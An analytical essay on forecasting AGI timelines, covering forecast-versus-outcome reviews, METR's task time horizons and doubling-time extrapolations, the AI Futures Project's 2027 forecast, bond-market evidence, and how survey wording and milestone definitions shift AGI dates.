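In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He examined his own predictions, those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a survey of AI researchers, statements by company leaders, and AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

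Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen. He puts actual progress at 70–90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
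| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
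| Large effects on GDP and employment | Todd and most others: none yet | None yet |

Forecasters made their biggest mistakes about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem until about 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthroughs, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

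Todd blames some of his errors on how he read the trend. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the recent burst of progress would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the faster and slower ones, but the faster one continued. He also failed to appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

His comparison is good evidence that not all talk of fast progress is hype, but it doesn't show whether the experts' 2050 forecast for AGI is wrong. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% in about thirteen months, roughly a fifth of the time he had allowed. Dividing the experts' wait for AGI by five would move their forecast to about 2031. But the forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment were right, and dividing by five would have made those forecasts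 much worse.

Most questions that forecasters can score within eighteen months are about benchmarks and revenue. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to train on. Forecasters might underestimate every one of these results and still be right that the last few abilities needed for AGI will take decades. The results should make us suspicious of slow forecasts, particularly those that depended on mathematics or programming staying hard, but we can't work out from them how many years to cut from a forecast about every occupation.

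### Extending a trend in task length

Many forecasts that AGI is near start from a graph by METR. Its researchers give AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can. For each agent, they draw a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

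The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

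By spring 2026, the best models could do so many of the tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40.

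METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a slower longer-run trend, with a doubling time of 196.5 days, or about six and a half months.

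To extend the trend, we need to know how many doublings separate today's horizon from the target:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Suppose Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 50-fold, or double about 5.6 times. Models would reach the target in about 20 months (May 2028) if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in about three years (September 2029) if it doubles every 196.5 days.

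An employer would usually want a success rate above 50%, and the horizon is much shorter at higher rates. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon was at most an eighth as long. At the same ratio, Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of five hours. If METR's type of curve still held at 99% success, Astra's horizon at that rate would be about two and a half minutes.

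An eighth is three halvings, so it takes three more doublings to do at 80% what a model can now do at 50%, and about ten to do it at 99%. The table gives the resulting dates, assuming the trend continues and the ratios stay the same.

| Length of task | Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 50% | 2026 | 2026 |
| Working week | 80% | 2027 | 2028 |
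| Working week | 99% | 2029 | 2032 |
| Working year | 50% | 2028 | 2029 |
| Working year | 80% | 2029 | 2031 |
| Working year | 99% | 2031 | 2035 |

Two people who accept the same graph and starting point can differ by seven years about when AI will handle a year-long project, because they require different success rates or expect different doubling times.

The 99% rows are the least reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 99% figures also depend on how difficulty rises with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take a person two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those which take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier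 for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so correcting an error of that size would move the dates in the table by four to eight months.

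### From tidy tasks to real jobs

A much larger uncertainty is whether METR's tasks resemble paid work. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR times are more like new freelancers than employees who know the project. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

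METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He looks at how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. METR's trend implies a length 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a similar gap.

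If the time horizon for real work stayed below the trend by a constant factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or between a year and a half and three years. That would delay the forecasts without changing much else. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a separate trend, but if the gap keeps growing, dates based on METR's graph will be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

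### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, brought its forecasts forward sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

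Their argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research again. The biggest reason for the new dates was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

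They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the growth in staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

These methods agree more closely than independent ones probably would. Several depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so an error in either could shift several of the dates together. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, the model, the measurement or both may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

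Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile, so it should come later. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the easier milestone by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give the harder one a 35–65% chance before 2028. The forecasts were made six months apart, and the panel's question included a limit on cost, but neither seems enough to explain such a large difference. The main dispute is whether AI research will speed itself up, and agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't settle it.

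### What would bond investors do?

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using financial markets to test short timelines. They argued that if investors expected AI to cause explosive economic growth soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would like to borrow against their future income. With few savers and many borrowers, interest rates rise. Economists often write the relationship in this form:

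r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

The argument also applies to catastrophe, because people who think AI will probably kill them within ten years have no reason to save for retirement either. When Chow and his co-authors published their argument, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%, so they concluded that investors weren't expecting either outcome in the next few decades.

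One reply is that even a substantial chance of AGI would raise rates less than the formula seems to imply. With the same ρ and γ, if investors see a 20% chance that everyone will be ten times richer in ten years and an 80% chance of ordinary growth, the real rate on a ten-year bond would be about 5%, only two points higher than without AGI. At a 50% chance, it would be about 9%. Interest rates could therefore be used to rule out near-certainty much more easily than a one-in-five chance, especially as rates also change for many other reasons.

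Investors might also be right about AGI but have little to gain by betting on it. Someone who bets on higher interest rates may lose money for years, and the winnings would be of little use because AGI would by then have made everyone rich or killed everyone. The incentive to trade, which normally corrects wrong prices, is therefore weak.

Growth might also be very uneven. If workers expect AI to take their jobs while shareholders collect the gains, many people will save more, which pushes interest rates down. In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields tended to fall in the weeks after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Greater anxiety about jobs, less fear of disaster, or several other explanations could fit this pattern, but it doesn't fit the idea that investors saw each release as a step towards explosive growth.

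AGI may also arrive without explosive growth. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while regulation, slow adoption and a shortage of factories limited growth. The bond market is therefore better evidence against explosive growth in the near future than against AGI.

### 2047 or 2116?

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about two milestones, assuming that nothing disrupted scientific progress:

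- High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

The combined forecast gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. In *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor argues on similar grounds that the second milestone should come only slightly after the first.

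AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so respondents didn't have to notice the conflict between the answers. The question about labour also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. It is easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing a surgeon, a plumber and a primary-school teacher.

A journalist could quote the first figure to show that AI researchers expected human-level AI within 25 years, or the second to show that they thought it was nearly a century away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had quoted the earlier date far more often. It pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling prevents selective quotation, but it doesn't show which of the two conflicting answers the researchers would keep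 if they saw both.

The survey is also out of date. The researchers answered before reasoning models, before agents that work for hours, and before any of the mathematical results of 2026. Even then, the median forecast for every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the median for every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. Shifts this large show that the dates were not precise estimates.

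Forecasting websites try to avoid such problems by setting conditions that leave less to interpretation. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, the best-known AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from its instructions. At the end of 2024, the median forecast was 2031.

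These four conditions vary greatly in difficulty for machines. The exam questions and programming problems were challenging when Metaculus wrote the question, but leading models now solve such problems easily. Assembling the model car requires a robot with skilful hands. An AI could do every office job in the world and still not qualify because it couldn't assemble the car. A system that met all four conditions, meanwhile, might still be unable to keep a client's affairs in order for a year. Precise conditions make a forecast easier to score, but they can also tie it to an outcome nobody cares much about.

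### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about exactly where the Bay Area begins, but someone driving there from the other side of the country can ignore the question until they get close, because every plausible border lies in the same direction.

This is a good answer to the claim that a vague term can't have a timeline. When Legg made his forecast in 2009, a few years' difference between definitions hardly mattered, because most of his colleagues thought AGI was many decades away under any of them. Preparing for AGI can also be worthwhile even if the term is vague.

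By the same reasoning, definitions matter more now than they did then. If AGI arrives in 2028 under one reasonable definition and in 2035 under another, someone choosing a degree or writing a law in 2026 needs to know which one a forecaster means. People who say AGI has already arrived are using a definition that current systems meet.

The comparison also has a weakness, because the proposed definitions of AGI may not describe a single goal. Building a machine that does all office work requires different advances from building one that can repair a boiler in an unfamiliar house. If progress in robotics stalled, AI could achieve the first and remain far from the second. People who treat the two as the same goal may therefore make the wrong decisions.

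### Forecasting without AGI

Some researchers would rather stop treating AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors, who object to OpenAI's economic definition, argue that the term makes people who want different things appear to agree. They say it also allows researchers to avoid specifying which abilities they want to build, and to present a choice about who should benefit from AI as purely technical. They want researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and give more people a say in choosing them.

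In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of AI ability will suddenly change the economy or the balance of power when a system reaches it. The first nuclear test was a milestone because everyone present could see that the bomb worked, and its military importance was obvious at once. But a new AI model affects the world only as firms build products around it, change how they work and learn where it fails, which can take decades. They therefore think that declaring AGI would give governments and businesses almost no guidance on what to do next.

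Their argument is strong for hospitals, schools and most offices, where people have to reorganise their work before they gain much from a new tool. It is weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model the day training finishes, because it has no customers to persuade and its staff already know how to work with the model. If Lifland and colleagues are right about feedback, an automated researcher would be a milestone even if nobody outside the company noticed for months.

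Forecasters can predict when AI will gain specific abilities without defining AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast is 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public, so we should know before 2050 which group was closest.

Early results are available for another of the institute's questions, about the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

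Specific forecasts can also mislead, because benchmark scores can rise quickly while the job the benchmark is supposed to represent changes little. Forecasters can reduce that problem by also asking about decisions, such as whether a hospital lets AI read scans without a radiologist, or whether an insurer will cover an AI's legal advice. Lifland and colleagues' definition of a superhuman researcher is close to such a question. If, at the end of 2027, a leading AI company would still choose the best human researchers without AI over its AI without researchers, that will count against their forecast, whatever anyone means by AGI.
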